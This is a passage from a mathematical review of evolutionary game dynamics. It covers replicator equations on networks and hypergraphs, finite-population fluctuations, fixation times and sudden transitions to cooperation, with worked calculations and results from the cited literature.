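dx_2/dt = G x_2(1 − x_2)

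The global fraction is x = (x_1 + x_2)/2. Let d be half the difference between x_1 and x_2. Averaging the two equations gives

dx/dt = G[x(1 − x) − d²]

The extra term d² cannot be calculated from x. Now let a fraction s of all comparisons be with someone from the other community. Under proportional imitation, the equations become

dx/dt = G[x(1 − x) − (1 − 2s)d²]

dd/dt = G d[(1 − 2s)(1 − x) − x]

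These two equations together are enough to predict x. The extra term disappears at s = 1/2, where the population is well mixed. All the cases in the table start with 50% cooperators overall.

| Cooperators in each community | Comparisons across communities | dx/dt at the start | x at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Any share | 0.050 | 88% |
| 90% and 10% | None | 0.018 | 72% |
| 100% and 0% | None | 0 | 50% |
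| 100% and 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 69% |

The same x leads to four different speeds, so no equation in x alone can cover all four cases.

### Communities that copy each other

Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020), in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, generalise this to any number of communities and strategies. For two strategies, their equations are equivalent to

dx_h/dt = Σ_k w_hk [(1 − x_h) x_k p(G) − x_h(1 − x_k) p(−G)]

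where x_h is the share of cooperators in community h and w_hk is the rate at which a member of h looks at members of k. As before, p(z) is the probability of copying someone who earns z more. With one well-mixed community and proportional imitation, this is the ordinary replicator equation. The same holds for several communities if they all start with the same shares and their members make comparisons equally often.

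In this model, communities determine who copies whom but not who plays whom. Payoffs depend on the strategy fractions of the whole population, so G is the same for everyone. If contact between communities is mutual, adding up the equations gives

dx/dt = Λ[p(G) − p(−G)]

where Λ is the rate at which cooperators and defectors meet. In a well-mixed population Λ is x(1 − x). With communities it depends on how the strategies are spread over them, but it cannot be negative. So for two strategies, connected communities with mutual contact change the speed but not the direction, and the population reaches the same end state as under the replicator equation.

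With more strategies, Como and colleagues prove convergence only for potential games, in which payoff differences are the slopes of a single function of the strategy fractions. Coordination games, congestion games and all games with two strategies are potential games. The proof relies on this function never decreasing, which holds because individuals switch, on balance, to better-paid strategies. From any start with all strategies present, the population converges to a Nash equilibrium (a state in which no strategy would earn more than those in use) if there are finitely many such equilibria and each contains all strategies. For other potential games, the theorem also allows some end states in which a missing strategy would have earned more.

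The copying rule determines whether the communities also become alike. In a simulated congestion game with three strategies, the global fractions reached the Nash equilibrium under both proportional imitation and a Fermi-type rule. The two communities ended with the same mix of strategies under the Fermi-type rule but kept different mixes under proportional imitation, because under that rule nobody copies anyone once all strategies earn the same. In rock-paper-scissors, which is not a potential game, the population kept oscillating. This doesn't require communities, since the ordinary replicator equation also cycles in that version of the game.

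Unequal contact between communities can make a strategy spread. In one example, two strategies earn the same payoff, and each community uses only one of them. If the first community looks at the second twice as often as the second looks at the first, the second community's strategy spreads.

One-sided contact can even preserve a strategy that always earns less. Suppose 70% of the population live in a community where everyone uses the worse strategy, and the other 30% sometimes copy them but are never copied in return. With the rates that Como and colleagues use, the better strategy settles at 53% of the smaller community instead of taking over. This happens only if players sometimes copy others who earn less. Under proportional imitation, where they never do, the better strategy would take over the smaller community.

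The results also depend on payoffs being global. For example, in the stag hunt where cooperators earn 2x − 1 more than defectors, 90% of one community and 30% of an equally large one might cooperate at first. Overall, x is 60%, so the replicator equation predicts full cooperation, and the community equations agree as long as the communities copy each other. But if people play with and copy only members of their own community, the first community ends in full cooperation and the second in full defection, so x falls to 50%. To predict this, the equations need a separate payoff gap for each community as well as a separate fraction of cooperators.

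### Communities with different numbers of neighbours

*Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) studies networks on which everyone in a community has the same degree and few links connect different communities. Its equation averages Ohtsuki and Nowak's payoff corrections for each degree, weighted by the share of players with that degree. The only variable is still x. Cassese considers the equation a good approximation for networks with at least 100,000 players.

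For the donation game, Cassese proves from this equation that cooperation spreads under death-birth updating if b/c is above the average degree. Under imitation updating, b/c must be above the average degree plus 2. Without any links between communities, b/c would have to exceed the largest degree under death-birth updating, or the largest degree plus 2 under imitation updating, for cooperation to win everywhere.

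These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If half of all players have three neighbours and half have nine, the average degree is 6, but Cassese's equation gives a death-birth threshold of only 3.9. This is probably too low, because Cassese averages the corrections separately from the speed of change, which also depends on the degree. For a given x, a community with degree k changes at a rate proportional to

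(k − 2)/(k − 1) × (b − kc)

Averaging this whole expression over the two communities gives a threshold of 6.8, slightly above the average degree.

At b/c = 7, payoffs favour cooperators in the community where individuals have three neighbours and defectors in the one where they have nine. If few links connect the communities, one may become mostly cooperators and the other mostly defectors, leaving x near one half, as in the example of two separate communities. A single x is adequate only if selection is so weak that copying between communities evens them out before payoffs can separate them. Otherwise each community needs its own variable.

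### One variable for each player

Madeo and Mocenni (2013), in *A New Mathematical Model for Evolutionary Games on Finite Networks of Players*, go down to single nodes. They imagine an infinite population inside each node, whose members play against members of neighbouring nodes but reproduce only within their own. If x_v is the share of cooperators inside node v, then

dx_v/dt = x_v(1 − x_v)(π_C,v − π_D,v)

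where π_C,v and π_D,v are what cooperators and defectors in node v earn against its neighbours.

This looks like the replicator equation, but x_v is the probability that player v cooperates under a mixed strategy, whereas x is the fraction of players who cooperate. The average is 0.5 both in a network where every node is at 0.5 and in one where half the nodes are at 0 and half are at 1. Only the nodes in the first network can change, because strategies do not travel along links. The equation therefore describes players who adjust their own mixed strategies, and it does not approximate players who copy their neighbours.

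Madeo and Mocenni show that all nodes follow the classical replicator equation, on any network, if they have the same payoff matrix, start with the same mix of strategies, and average their payoffs over neighbours. If payoffs are added up instead, nodes with more neighbours change faster, so all nodes must also have the same number of neighbours. Even then, they change at a different speed from the classical equation.

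The condition on starting mixes is easy to violate. In one simulation, a hub has five neighbours linked only to it. Two players each earn 1 if both use A, 1.1 if both use B and 0 otherwise. The hub starts with 1% A and the others with 99% A, so the average is 83%. A well-mixed population would end up using only A from any start above 52%. On this network everyone ends up using B, because the five neighbours play only against the hub, which starts with 99% B.

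In the donation game, however, the equation gives the same result on every network. A cooperator earns c less than a defector whatever the neighbours do, so every node with a mixed strategy moves towards defection. Even with a thousand variables, the equation can't predict the clusters of cooperators that form when players copy their neighbours.

Madeo and Mocenni found that cooperation sometimes survived in the prisoner's dilemma that Santos and Pacheco used, with T = 1.5. In this game a defector's advantage is half the share of cooperators among its neighbours. Once all the neighbours of a partly cooperative node defect, that advantage is zero and the node stays partly cooperative.

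### Mixed states that lose their stability

A network can also destabilise a mixture that is stable in a well-mixed population, as Mocenni, Moraes and Santos (2026), in *On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States*, note from earlier work. Consider a game in which players earn 1 if they use different strategies and 0 if they use the same one. A well-mixed population settles at one half. For two linked nodes, the equations are

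dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)(1 − 2x_2)

dx_2/dt = x_2(1 − x_2)(1 − 2x_1)

If both nodes start with the same mix, they also settle at one half. But if they start at 51% and 49%, they move apart and reach 90% and 10% after 8.4 units of time. In a well-mixed population, users of the more common strategy often meet each other and earn less, which pushes the population back towards one half. This correction does not happen within a node, because a node does not play against itself.

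The average of the two nodes stays at one half, so measuring only x would not reveal the change. On a star with a hub and five other nodes, the average changes too. If every node starts at one half except the hub, which starts slightly higher, the hub ends up using only A and the other five use only B, so the share of A falls from about one half to 17%.

Mocenni and colleagues study rest points at which some nodes use a pure strategy and others a mixed one. They show that, with two strategies, such a state is never asymptotically stable, so a population near it does not reliably return to it. The argument is the same as for two nodes. Near such a state, a mixed node's rate of change depends on its neighbours but not on its own share. The growth rates of small disturbances among the mixed nodes therefore sum to zero, so they cannot all be negative. If mixed nodes are linked and all nodes play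 the same game, some disturbances grow.

If the mixed nodes are not linked to each other, the equations have a continuous range of rest points. For example, suppose a player earns 1 for matching a neighbour, and a node has one neighbour who always uses A and one who always uses B. Both strategies then earn the same, so any mix is a rest point. Chance or small changes in the starting mix decide where such a node ends up, which limits how precise the equations' predictions can be.

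### Following whole groups

Equations for games in groups may need variables that describe more than pairs. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* tracks how often groups of each composition occur. Each player belongs to k groups of g players, and the variables are x and the probabilities that a cooperator's group contains 0, 1, ..., g − 1 other cooperators. These probabilities add up to 1 and, together with x, determine the compositions of defectors' groups, which leaves g independent variables. For g = 2, the method is the pair approximation.

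The closure extends the one for pairs: once we know a player's strategy, the composition of one of their groups tells us nothing about their other groups. Under weak selection, each composition can again be written in terms of x. For groups of three, let h = 2k − 3. The probability that both other members cooperate is

for a cooperator: (1 + hx)(2 + hx) / [(1 + h)(2 + h)]

for a defector: hx(1 + hx) / [(1 + h)(2 + h)]

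With seven groups per player and half the population cooperating, these are 31% and 23%, compared with 25% in a well-mixed population. As k grows, both approach x².

For any group size, the difference between the shares of cooperators around a cooperator and around a defector is

q_C − q_D = 1/[(k − 1)(g − 1)]

The weak-selection closure predicts a difference of 0.083 for seven groups of three. Explaining the thresholds that Wei and colleagues measured on sparse random hypergraphs requires a difference of about 0.12, so the closure probably underestimates the clustering there.

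The paper uses death-birth updating to determine when a single cooperator is more likely to take over than the 1/N expected by chance. In its donation game for groups, a cooperator pays c once per group and gives b to each of the other members. Cooperation is favoured if b/c is above k, whatever the group size, which is the same condition as for pairs.

In the linear public goods game, groups of three also give the same threshold as pairs, r = k/(k + 1). The framework based on information diversity gives the same value when players consult everyone in all their groups. Pairs are enough for both games because their payoffs depend only on the average number of cooperators.

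The extra variables matter when the game is nonlinear. Suppose that in groups of three, each further cooperator adds 1.5 times as much to the pot as the one before. In a well-mixed population, full defection and full cooperation are both stable when b/c is between 1.33 and 3, so the replicator equation predicts that a few cooperators will die out. The hyperedge approximation gives a single threshold in this range, 2.18 for very large k and 1.55 for k = 3. The two results are compatible because a lone cooperator can still take over by luck.

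The method can also describe copying that depends on a whole group. For example, if players favour the majority in a group, the threshold in the donation game rises above k. The pair approximation cannot show this effect because a pair includes only one of the focal player's co-members, and one player cannot form a majority.

The simulations used a hypergraph with five layers of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 nodes. The total is 93, which matches the paper's formula but not the 95 given in the figure caption. Each plotted point is an average over 2 million runs, and the points matched the predictions for both games. That many runs are needed because a lone cooperator takes over in only about 1% of them. With 2 million runs, the sampling error in the donation game's b/c threshold is about 0.015. The strength of selection was only 0.01, so the test provides little evidence about populations in which payoffs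 strongly affect copying.

The main text also describes the approximation as accurate on hypergraphs with unequal hyperdegrees. But the supplement reports discrepancies, while still finding that cooperation was favoured only above the predicted threshold.

Exact methods avoid the closure by tracing strategies back through the players they were copied from. According to the paper, these methods require about N^(g + 1) linear equations for each hypergraph and become infeasible for groups of four or more. For 93 players in groups of three, that is about 75 million equations, while the hyperedge approximation needs three variables for a population of any size.

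## How do finite populations depart from the equation?

The equations so far leave out chance, even those with a variable for every player. They also treat x as continuous, although with 1,000 players it can only move in steps of 0.001. A finite population therefore departs from the replicator equation even when it is well mixed. In a population of N players, average payoffs shift by an amount of order 1/N because nobody plays against themselves, and random choices of players make x fluctuate around its predicted path by an amount of order 1/√N. Eventually a strategy can also lose its last user and disappear for good. The time this takes ranges from a few units of time to longer than any simulation could run.

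### Nobody plays against themselves

Suppose that every possible group of g players plays the public goods game, and that n of the N players cooperate. A cooperator has n − 1 cooperators among the other N − 1 players, whereas a defector has n. Their average payoffs are

π_C = r[1 + (g − 1)(n − 1)/(N − 1)] − 1

π_D = r(g − 1)n/(N − 1)

and the difference is

π_C − π_D = r(N − g)/(N − 1) − 1

The number of cooperators cancels, so the threshold that Burgio and colleagues calculated for an even start holds from any starting share:

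r = (N − 1)/(N − g)

For groups of five, this is 1.004 with 1,000 players, compared with the 1.8 given earlier for ten. At r = 1.5, ten players therefore move towards full defection, although the replicator equation predicts full cooperation. A cooperator who switches to defection loses 0.5 per group, because each token returns 1.5 to the player who contributes it. But every other player loses 0.67 per group on average, so the new defector ends up ahead of them. Because imitation depends on who earns more, others may copy the defector even though the switch made everyone worse off.

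In other games, the shift moves a rest point. In *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift*, Galla (2010) uses a hawk-dove game in which a hawk earns −0.5 against a hawk and 1 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 0.5 against a dove. The replicator equation has a stable mixture of half hawks and half doves. In a finite population of N players, hawks and doves earn the same when there are N/2 + 1 hawks, which is 51 hawks among 100 players.

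### Fluctuations around the predicted path

The random change in x over one unit of time is of order 1/√N, as in the expansion by Traulsen and colleagues, because it is the sum of N random steps of size 1/N.

At a stable mixture, payoffs keep pulling the population back, so the fluctuations do not accumulate. If the pull is a times the distance from the mixture, and chance adds a variance of s²/N per unit of time, the typical distance settles at

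√(s²/(2aN))

Galla uses the copying rule of Traulsen and colleagues, under which a player copies an equally successful player half the time. At full selection strength, a and s² are both 1/4, so the typical distance is 1/√(2N). This is 7 percentage points with 100 players and 0.7 with 10,000. With 100 players, the fluctuations are seven times as large as the one-player shift. If selection is ten times weaker, the pull is also ten times weaker, and the typical distance with 100 players rises to 22 percentage points.

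This balance also explains drift reversal, where "drift" again means the average direction of change. Within 1/√(2N) of the mixture, chance increases the squared distance from it faster than payoffs reduce it, so a simulation that starts exactly at a stable mixture will at first seem to leave it. With 100 players, the population tends to move away from the mixture when hawks make up between about 43% and 57%, and towards it otherwise. Galla confirmed this with a million runs for each of several population sizes. He shows that the direction depends on where the population is, whereas earlier work averaged over all starting points and found a single population size at which the direction reverses.

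How likely is a large departure? Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, prove a bound for a wide class of processes in which one player revises at a time. Over a fixed period, the probability that any strategy fraction ever differs from the predicted one by ε or more is at most

constant × e^(−cε²N)

once N is large enough. For a given deviation, this probability falls exponentially with N. To halve the deviation without weakening the bound, we need four times as many players, in line with the 1/√N scaling.

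Like Schlag's theorem, the bound does not cover the long run. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018), in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*, write it with a constant c that depends on the length of the period, and point out that it no longer applies when this length is comparable with the population size. A long simulation can therefore end far from the equation's prediction, even if N is large.

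### How long until one strategy takes over?

Benaïm and Weibull give two conditions under which a finite population is certain to end with a single strategy. The first is that players never switch to a strategy that nobody uses. The second is that whenever some but not all players use a strategy, one of its users might abandon it. The Fermi rule meets both conditions. How long the population takes to reach a single strategy depends on the game.

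Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, calculate how long a strategy with a single user takes to spread through a population of size N under the Moran process, counting only the runs in which it takes over. In units of N steps, the average time is of order ln N if one strategy dominates and exactly N − 1 if the strategies are equivalent, and it grows exponentially with N if they coexist in a stable mixture. In any given game, both strategies need the same average time, even if their chances of taking over are very different. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) notes that when the strategies are equivalent, the average over all runs is shorter.

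The same pattern appears when a population starts evenly split. The table gives approximate times for the copying rule in Galla's hawk-dove game. In the first row, one strategy always earns Δ/2 more than the other, where Δ is the maximal payoff difference.

| Game | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy dominates | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Both strategies always earn the same | 69 | 139 | 1,390 |
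| Hawk-dove | 370,000 | 10^11 | 10^113 |

When one strategy dominates, the share of the other soon shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. The share therefore falls from one half to 1/N in a time proportional to ln N, like the relaxation time T used earlier for the public goods game.

When payoffs are equal, x follows a random walk. Its variance grows by an amount of order 1/N per unit of time, so x takes about N units of time to reach 0 or 1.

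To lose a strategy, a population at a stable mixture has to move against the pull of payoffs, so each step away from the mixture is less likely than the step back. The population must by chance move through a number of these steps proportional to N. The probability of this is a product of that many factors below 1, so the waiting time grows exponentially with N. In the hawk-dove game, adding ten players multiplies the waiting time by about 14. The donation game has no such obstacle near full cooperation or full defection.

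In bistable games, one strategy takes over quickly because payoffs push the population towards one of the two ends. Even if the population starts at the unstable rest point, the takeover time is of order ln N, because the first deviations are of order 1/√N and then grow exponentially.

The prisoner's dilemma that Santos and Pacheco used is an intermediate case. A defector's advantage shrinks to zero as cooperators become rare, because there is hardly anyone left to exploit. The last cooperators then disappear mostly by chance, and Antal and Scheuring's results give a time of order √N for games of this kind.

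### What a simulation at a stable mixture measures

Takeover at a stable mixture can take longer than any feasible run, so the long-run result of the process is of little use here. In simulations, we instead measure the quasi-stationary distribution, which is the distribution of strategy fractions in a finite population given that no strategy has yet taken over. In the hawk-dove game, it is centred near one half and has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2N). To estimate such a distribution, we discard the beginning of each run and any run in which a strategy has already disappeared. Galla also excludes such runs when comparing simulated fluctuations with theory in a rock-paper-scissors game.

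If the finished runs are included, the average final share of hawks in the hawk-dove game is 90% rather than 50%, because hawks take over about nine times as often as doves. The one-player shift causes this imbalance. In Antal and Scheuring's formula, the odds depend on a product over all possible numbers of hawks, where each factor is the probability of losing a hawk divided by the probability of gaining one. If payoffs were equal at exactly N/2 hawks, the factors above and below this number would cancel. But the mixture is at N/2 + 1, so two factors of about 1/3 remain, which gives odds of nine to one at any large N. The equation describes the mixture well, but it can't be used to predict which strategy will eventually take over.

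A simulation can also pause at a rest point that is not stable. In an example by Zino and colleagues, the payoff gap in favour of the first strategy is

−(4x − 3)(4x − 1)²

This is zero at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, and positive at all other values below 3/4. Under the deterministic equation, a population that starts below 1/4 therefore stops at 1/4. In simulations with 2,500 and 25,000 players, x stayed near 1/4 for a while, then crossed it by chance and rose to 3/4, where it remained for the rest of the run. Ending a simulation while x was still near 1/4 would therefore give the wrong final mixture.

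Zino and colleagues prove that, for a class of well-mixed games that includes this one, the population leaves unstable rest points within a time of order N ln N but stays near stable ones for a time exponential in N. They saw similar behaviour on a random network with about 100 neighbours per player and on a square lattice. However, these networks determined only whom players copied, and payoffs still depended on the whole population.

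### When can luck choose the winner?

If players compare average payoffs and copy only those with higher ones, a strategy that always earns less can never gain a user. Chance affects how long it survives but cannot make it win. In the public goods game, whether r is above or below the shifted threshold therefore determines which strategy wins in every run.

The takeover time remains random even in very large populations. For groups of three with r = 0.8 and 1,000 players, it has the average of 67 time steps calculated earlier and a standard deviation of about 11.5. A larger population raises the average but not the standard deviation, because nearly all the variation comes from the wait for the last few cooperators to switch.

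The Fermi rule also allows players to copy someone who earns less, so the worse strategy can win by luck. If it always earns G less than the other and starts with n users, Antal and Scheuring's formula gives its probability of taking over as

(e^(βGn) − 1)/(e^(βGN) − 1)

For G = 0.2, β = 1 and an even start, the probability that the lower-paying strategy takes over is 27% with ten players, 0.7% with 50 and 0.005% with 100. With β = 0.1, it is again 27% with 100 players, because it depends only on the product βGN. Weak selection brings the Fermi rule closer to the replicator equation in an infinite population, but in a finite one it also gives chance more influence.

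A strategy that starts with very few users can disappear even in a large population. If a single player initially uses the better strategy in this example with β = 1, that strategy disappears with probability 82%, even among a million players. The replicator equation predicts that the better strategy always takes over, however small its initial share.

Single-game payoffs also let the worse strategy gain users by luck, even under proportional imitation.

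A population can even stop at a mixture if players compare average payoffs and copy only the strategy that earns more. In Galla's hawk-dove game with 100 players, hawks earn more than doves when there are fewer than 51 hawks and less when there are more than 51, so the number of hawks can only move towards 51. At 51, both strategies earn the same and nobody copies anyone again, which Galla calls internal absorption. Neither strategy takes over, because the condition that someone might always abandon a strategy no longer holds. With an odd number of players, the payoffs are never exactly equal, and the population keeps switching between the two numbers of hawks on either side of the point where they would be.

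Apart from speed, this rule has the same deterministic limit as the one that tosses a coin when payoffs are equal. But the population freezes under this rule, whereas under the coin-toss rule it fluctuates for an exponentially long time and then loses a strategy. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* describes a related trap.

 As selection becomes infinitely strong in this 2009 paper, a population with a stable mixture gets stuck around it and cannot reach either end.

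A population freezes only if a mixture of strategies attracts it. Galla also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −s for a loss. When s is below 1, the equation's solutions spiral inwards, and most runs froze with equal numbers of all three strategies. The share of runs that ended with a single strategy fell in proportion to 1/N. When s was above 1, every run ended with a single strategy. Galla doubts that real people imitate this strictly, and cites experiments that may rule it out.

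### A cycle that ends

Some games have neither a dominant strategy nor a stable mixture. In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari study such a game between N senders and N receivers. A sender sees the result of a coin toss and either reports it truthfully or lies. A receiver then either believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if they end up with the correct result, and otherwise the sender wins. Players copy only others in the same role, using proportional imitation and payoffs from single games.

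Let x be the share of liars among senders and y the share of believers among receivers. The stakes of a role are the difference between its payoffs for winning and losing, and γ is the receivers' stakes divided by the senders'. If time is measured in suitable units, the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −γ y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

Lying spreads while most receivers believe, and disbelief spreads while most senders lie, so the shares of liars and disbelievers cycle forever. The starting point determines the size of the cycle. Over a full cycle, senders and receivers each win half the time.

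With N = 1,000, simulations followed the predicted cycle for about one period, then moved away from it until only one strategy remained in each role. In one run with γ = 0.5, liars died out and then believers took over, so receivers won every game from then on.

A random change moves the population to a slightly larger or smaller cycle, and the equations do not return it to the original one. These changes accumulate as they do between equivalent strategies, which explains why the average time to fixation grows linearly with N. Vieira and Fontanari found this growth in populations of up to 800 players per role. For N = 50, their simulations agreed with a direct numerical solution of the random process.

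In 100,000 simulations for each setting, with N = 100, 200, 400 and 800, the role with lower stakes usually won. Under proportional imitation, its players copy with a lower probability, so its strategies change more slowly. The other role therefore tends to lose one of its strategies first. For example, once all senders lie, disbelieving is always better, and receivers have plenty of time to learn this.

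As N grows, the probability that receivers win approaches 1 below the threshold γ = 1 and 0 above it. At the threshold, all four possible end states are equally likely. The curves for different N coincided when plotted against (γ − 1)N^0.2, so the range of γ in which either role has a real chance of winning shrinks slowly, by only 37% when the number of players increases tenfold.

The starting shares can also matter, but less in large populations. With N = 100, a small γ and only 10% believers at the start, believers were much more likely to take over than disbelievers. Senders quickly adapted to the many disbelievers by telling the truth, and once all senders were truthful, believing was the better strategy. As N increased, the rarer strategy had this advantage only at ever smaller values of γ, because larger populations followed the cycle for longer, which erased the effect of the starting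 shares.

A larger population therefore follows the cycle for longer, but its final state is no closer to the equation's prediction. Under the equation, neither role wins permanently, while in a large finite population the slower role almost certainly does.

If the cycles grow instead of staying the same size, strategies disappear sooner. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, simulate rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss. Under the replicator equation, the population moves ever closer to using a single strategy, but each strategy always recovers. In a simulation with 1,024 players, rock and paper died out, though which strategy survives is random.

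### Three outcomes from one start

Chance can also determine which of two end states a population reaches when it starts near the boundary between them. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) models cooperators, defectors and punishers who play in random groups of 50. Cooperators and punishers each contribute 1, which is doubled and divided among the other members. Punishers also pay up to 1.5 each for an institution that fines defectors 3 and cooperators 0.6, but the institution works only if a group has at least about ten punishers.

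The replicator equation has two stable end states here, all punishers and all defectors. Starting from 25% punishers, it predicts all punishers if 10% of players cooperate and all defectors if 30% do. Simulations with 10,000 players closely followed both predictions.

Ishikawa and Fontanari then started four runs with 25% punishers and 11.052% cooperators, very close to the boundary. Two runs ended with only punishers, one with only cooperators and one with only defectors. Full cooperation is not a stable state of the equation, because a few defectors could always invade it. But near this boundary the equation leads to a state with almost no defectors, and in a finite population the last defectors can disappear. Cooperators can then take over, with no defectors left to exploit them.

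This can also happen far from any boundary. When the fine for cooperators is only 0.15, the equation leads to full defection from every start that includes all three strategies. Punishers first drive defectors almost to extinction. Cooperators, who avoid the cost of the institution, then replace the punishers, and the remaining defectors spread. With 10,000 players, of whom 50% punish and 5% cooperate at the start, the last defector almost always disappears before defectors can spread again, and cooperators take over.

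Cooperators do better here if they are rare at first, since punishers then have more time to eliminate the defectors. For any fixed starting share, the equation's prediction becomes correct as the population grows, but slowly. The range of starting shares from which cooperators are likely to win shrinks with population size N as N^(−0.15), so a tenfold larger population narrows it by only 29%.

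## Can the equation predict sudden jumps to cooperation?

In a prisoner's dilemma that people play partly in pairs and partly in groups of three, the replicator equation predicts that cooperation appears suddenly once three-player games are common enough. This prediction requires many connections, players in similar positions, a suitable copying rule and a large population, so it tests all the conditions at once. Simulations match it closely on random hypergraphs with about 20 games per player, but the jump disappears on lattices.

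### The game

*Explosive Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Higher-Order Networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2024) combines a two-player game with a three-player version of it. In the simulations, the two-player game has payoffs T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. This is the donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1, so defecting earns 0.1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

The three-player game has the same payoffs when a player's two co-players act alike, and two new ones, G and W, when they act differently. (G is a payoff here, not the payoff gap.)

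| The two co-players | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | T = 1.1 | −0.1 |
| One cooperates, one defects | G | W | G − W = 0.5 |
| Both defect | S = −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

In a group of three, a player therefore benefits from being the second cooperator but not the first or the third. The replicator equation depends on G and W only through a = 2(G − W), which is 1 in this example.

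Each player uses the same strategy in all games, and a fraction δ of each player's games are three-player games. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, defines δ as a share of all groups, but its method for building the hypergraphs makes δ a share of each player's games.

### Why cooperation appears suddenly

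In a well-mixed population with a share x of cooperators, two random co-players act differently with probability 2x(1 − x). The average payoff gap in three-player games is therefore

0.5 × 2x(1 − x) − 0.1 × [1 − 2x(1 − x)] = 1.2x(1 − x) − 0.1

The gap in pair games is always −0.1. Weighting the two by δ and 1 − δ gives

π_C − π_D = 1.2δx(1 − x) − 0.1

This gap is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 0.3δ − 0.1. If δ is below 1/3, defectors earn more at every x, and cooperation dies out from any starting level. At δ = 1/3 the gap reaches zero only at x = 1/2, where cooperators earn 0.2 more than defectors in three-player games and 0.1 less in pair games, which are twice as common.

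When δ > 1/3, the equation has two rest points between 0 and 1, which are the solutions of x(1 − x) = 1/(12δ). The upper one is stable. The lower one is unstable and is the critical mass, the share of cooperators a population needs at the start for cooperation to survive.

| δ | Critical mass | Stable share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | None | 0% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.34 | 43% | 57% |
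| 0.40 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 90% |

Full defection is also stable at every δ in the table. A population that starts with 60% cooperators therefore ends with none if δ is slightly below 1/3 and with at least 50% if δ is slightly above it. No pair game with two strategies can produce this jump in a well-mixed population, because its payoff gap is linear in x and can cross zero only once.

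For other payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold that Civilini and colleagues derive can be written as

δ_c = (√(T − 1) + √(−S))² / (a + T − 1 − S)

and the share of cooperators at which the two rest points appear is

√(−S) / (√(T − 1) + √(−S))

With a = 2, for example, the threshold falls to 0.18, but cooperation still appears at 50%.

Just below the threshold, the gap near x = 1/2 is negative but tiny, so cooperation almost stops declining there. Under the Fermi rule with average payoffs and β = 1, the share of cooperators takes about 600 time steps to fall from 90% to 10% at δ = 0.32, compared with 88 if all games are played in pairs.

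### Simulations on random hypergraphs

Civilini and colleagues simulated 1,500 players who each played 20 games on average. That average is 2.7 times ln N, so the hypergraphs were well above the density needed to connect the population. Focal players compared themselves with a random neighbour under the Fermi rule. Payoffs were summed over all games, but setting β to 1/20 offset the average number of games. The rule gives the tanh form of the replicator equation, which has the same rest points as the standard form.

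The peaks of the quasi-stationary distribution agreed with the predicted stable shares at every δ shown. Finding the threshold was harder, because near it a finite population can cross from one state to the other by chance. At δ = 0.34, the stable share is only 14 percentage points above the critical mass, and with 1,500 players the typical fluctuation is about 11 points. Civilini and colleagues therefore measured how strongly x fluctuated in populations of different sizes, starting at 300 players. The fluctuations peak near the threshold, and extrapolating the peak's position to an infinite population gave δ_c = 0.334 ± 0.005, compared with the predicted 0.333.

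The results were similar for values of β spanning two orders of magnitude and for a wide range of average hyperdegrees. The simulations also agreed with the equation in the 2023 version, which uses T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and a = 5. These values make every payoff gap five times as large and leave the rest points unchanged.

In *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, Villegas and Meloni (2026) repeated the test with 20,000 players and a new random hypergraph for each run. They measured the critical mass as the starting share of cooperators from which half the runs reached the cooperative state. Both the critical mass and the stable share followed the predicted curves.

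Near this share, whether the population reaches cooperation depends on chance. Their formula for δ = 0.5 implies that with 500 players, the probability of reaching cooperation rises from 10% to 90% as the initial share rises from about 11% to 31%. With 20,000 players, the same increase occurs between 19.6% and 22.7%. The width of this range shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of players, and simulations with 500 to 50,000 players followed the formula.

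These hypergraphs are also favourable to the equation because their groups rarely overlap. Pairs and triples form independently, so two players who share a game have less than a 2% chance of sharing a second one when N = 1,500 and δ = 1/3. Real groups overlap far more. Malizia, Lamata-Otín and colleagues found that in models of contagion and synchronization, sudden jumps and bistability require low overlap among groups of the same size. If the same is true of games, the predicted jump could disappear in a population where the same people keep meeting in different groups.

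### When a lone cooperator breaks even

The jump shrinks as S approaches zero from below. With T = 1.1 and a = 1, cooperation appears at 50% when S = −0.1 and at 24% when S = −0.01. At S = 0 the jump vanishes and the threshold is δ = 1/11. Villegas and Meloni call this the tricritical point, because it separates gradual transitions from sudden ones.

As S rises above zero, cooperators appear gradually if δ is below 1/11 and suddenly if it is above 1/11. The sudden change is hard to reverse. At δ = 0.4, for example, a few cooperators can spread once S is positive, until their share reaches 77%. If S falls again, cooperation survives until S = −0.154, where it drops from 55% to zero.

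At S = 0 itself, rare cooperators are at almost no disadvantage, which makes finite populations depart from the equation in an unusual way. The payoff gap is

π_C − π_D = (1.1δ − 0.1)x − 1.1δx²

If δ is below 1/11 and x is small, the first term dominates and cooperators decline at a rate proportional to x². At δ = 1/11 the first term is zero, so they decline at a rate proportional to x³.

If this rate is proportional to x^m, a substantial decline takes a time of order x^(1 − m), during which chance adds a variance of order x^(2 − m)/N. Random fluctuations are comparable in size to the decline when this variance is about x², which gives x ≈ N^(−1/m). The average share of cooperators in the quasi-stationary distribution should therefore fall as N^(−1/2) below δ = 1/11, and as N^(−1/3) at the tricritical point.

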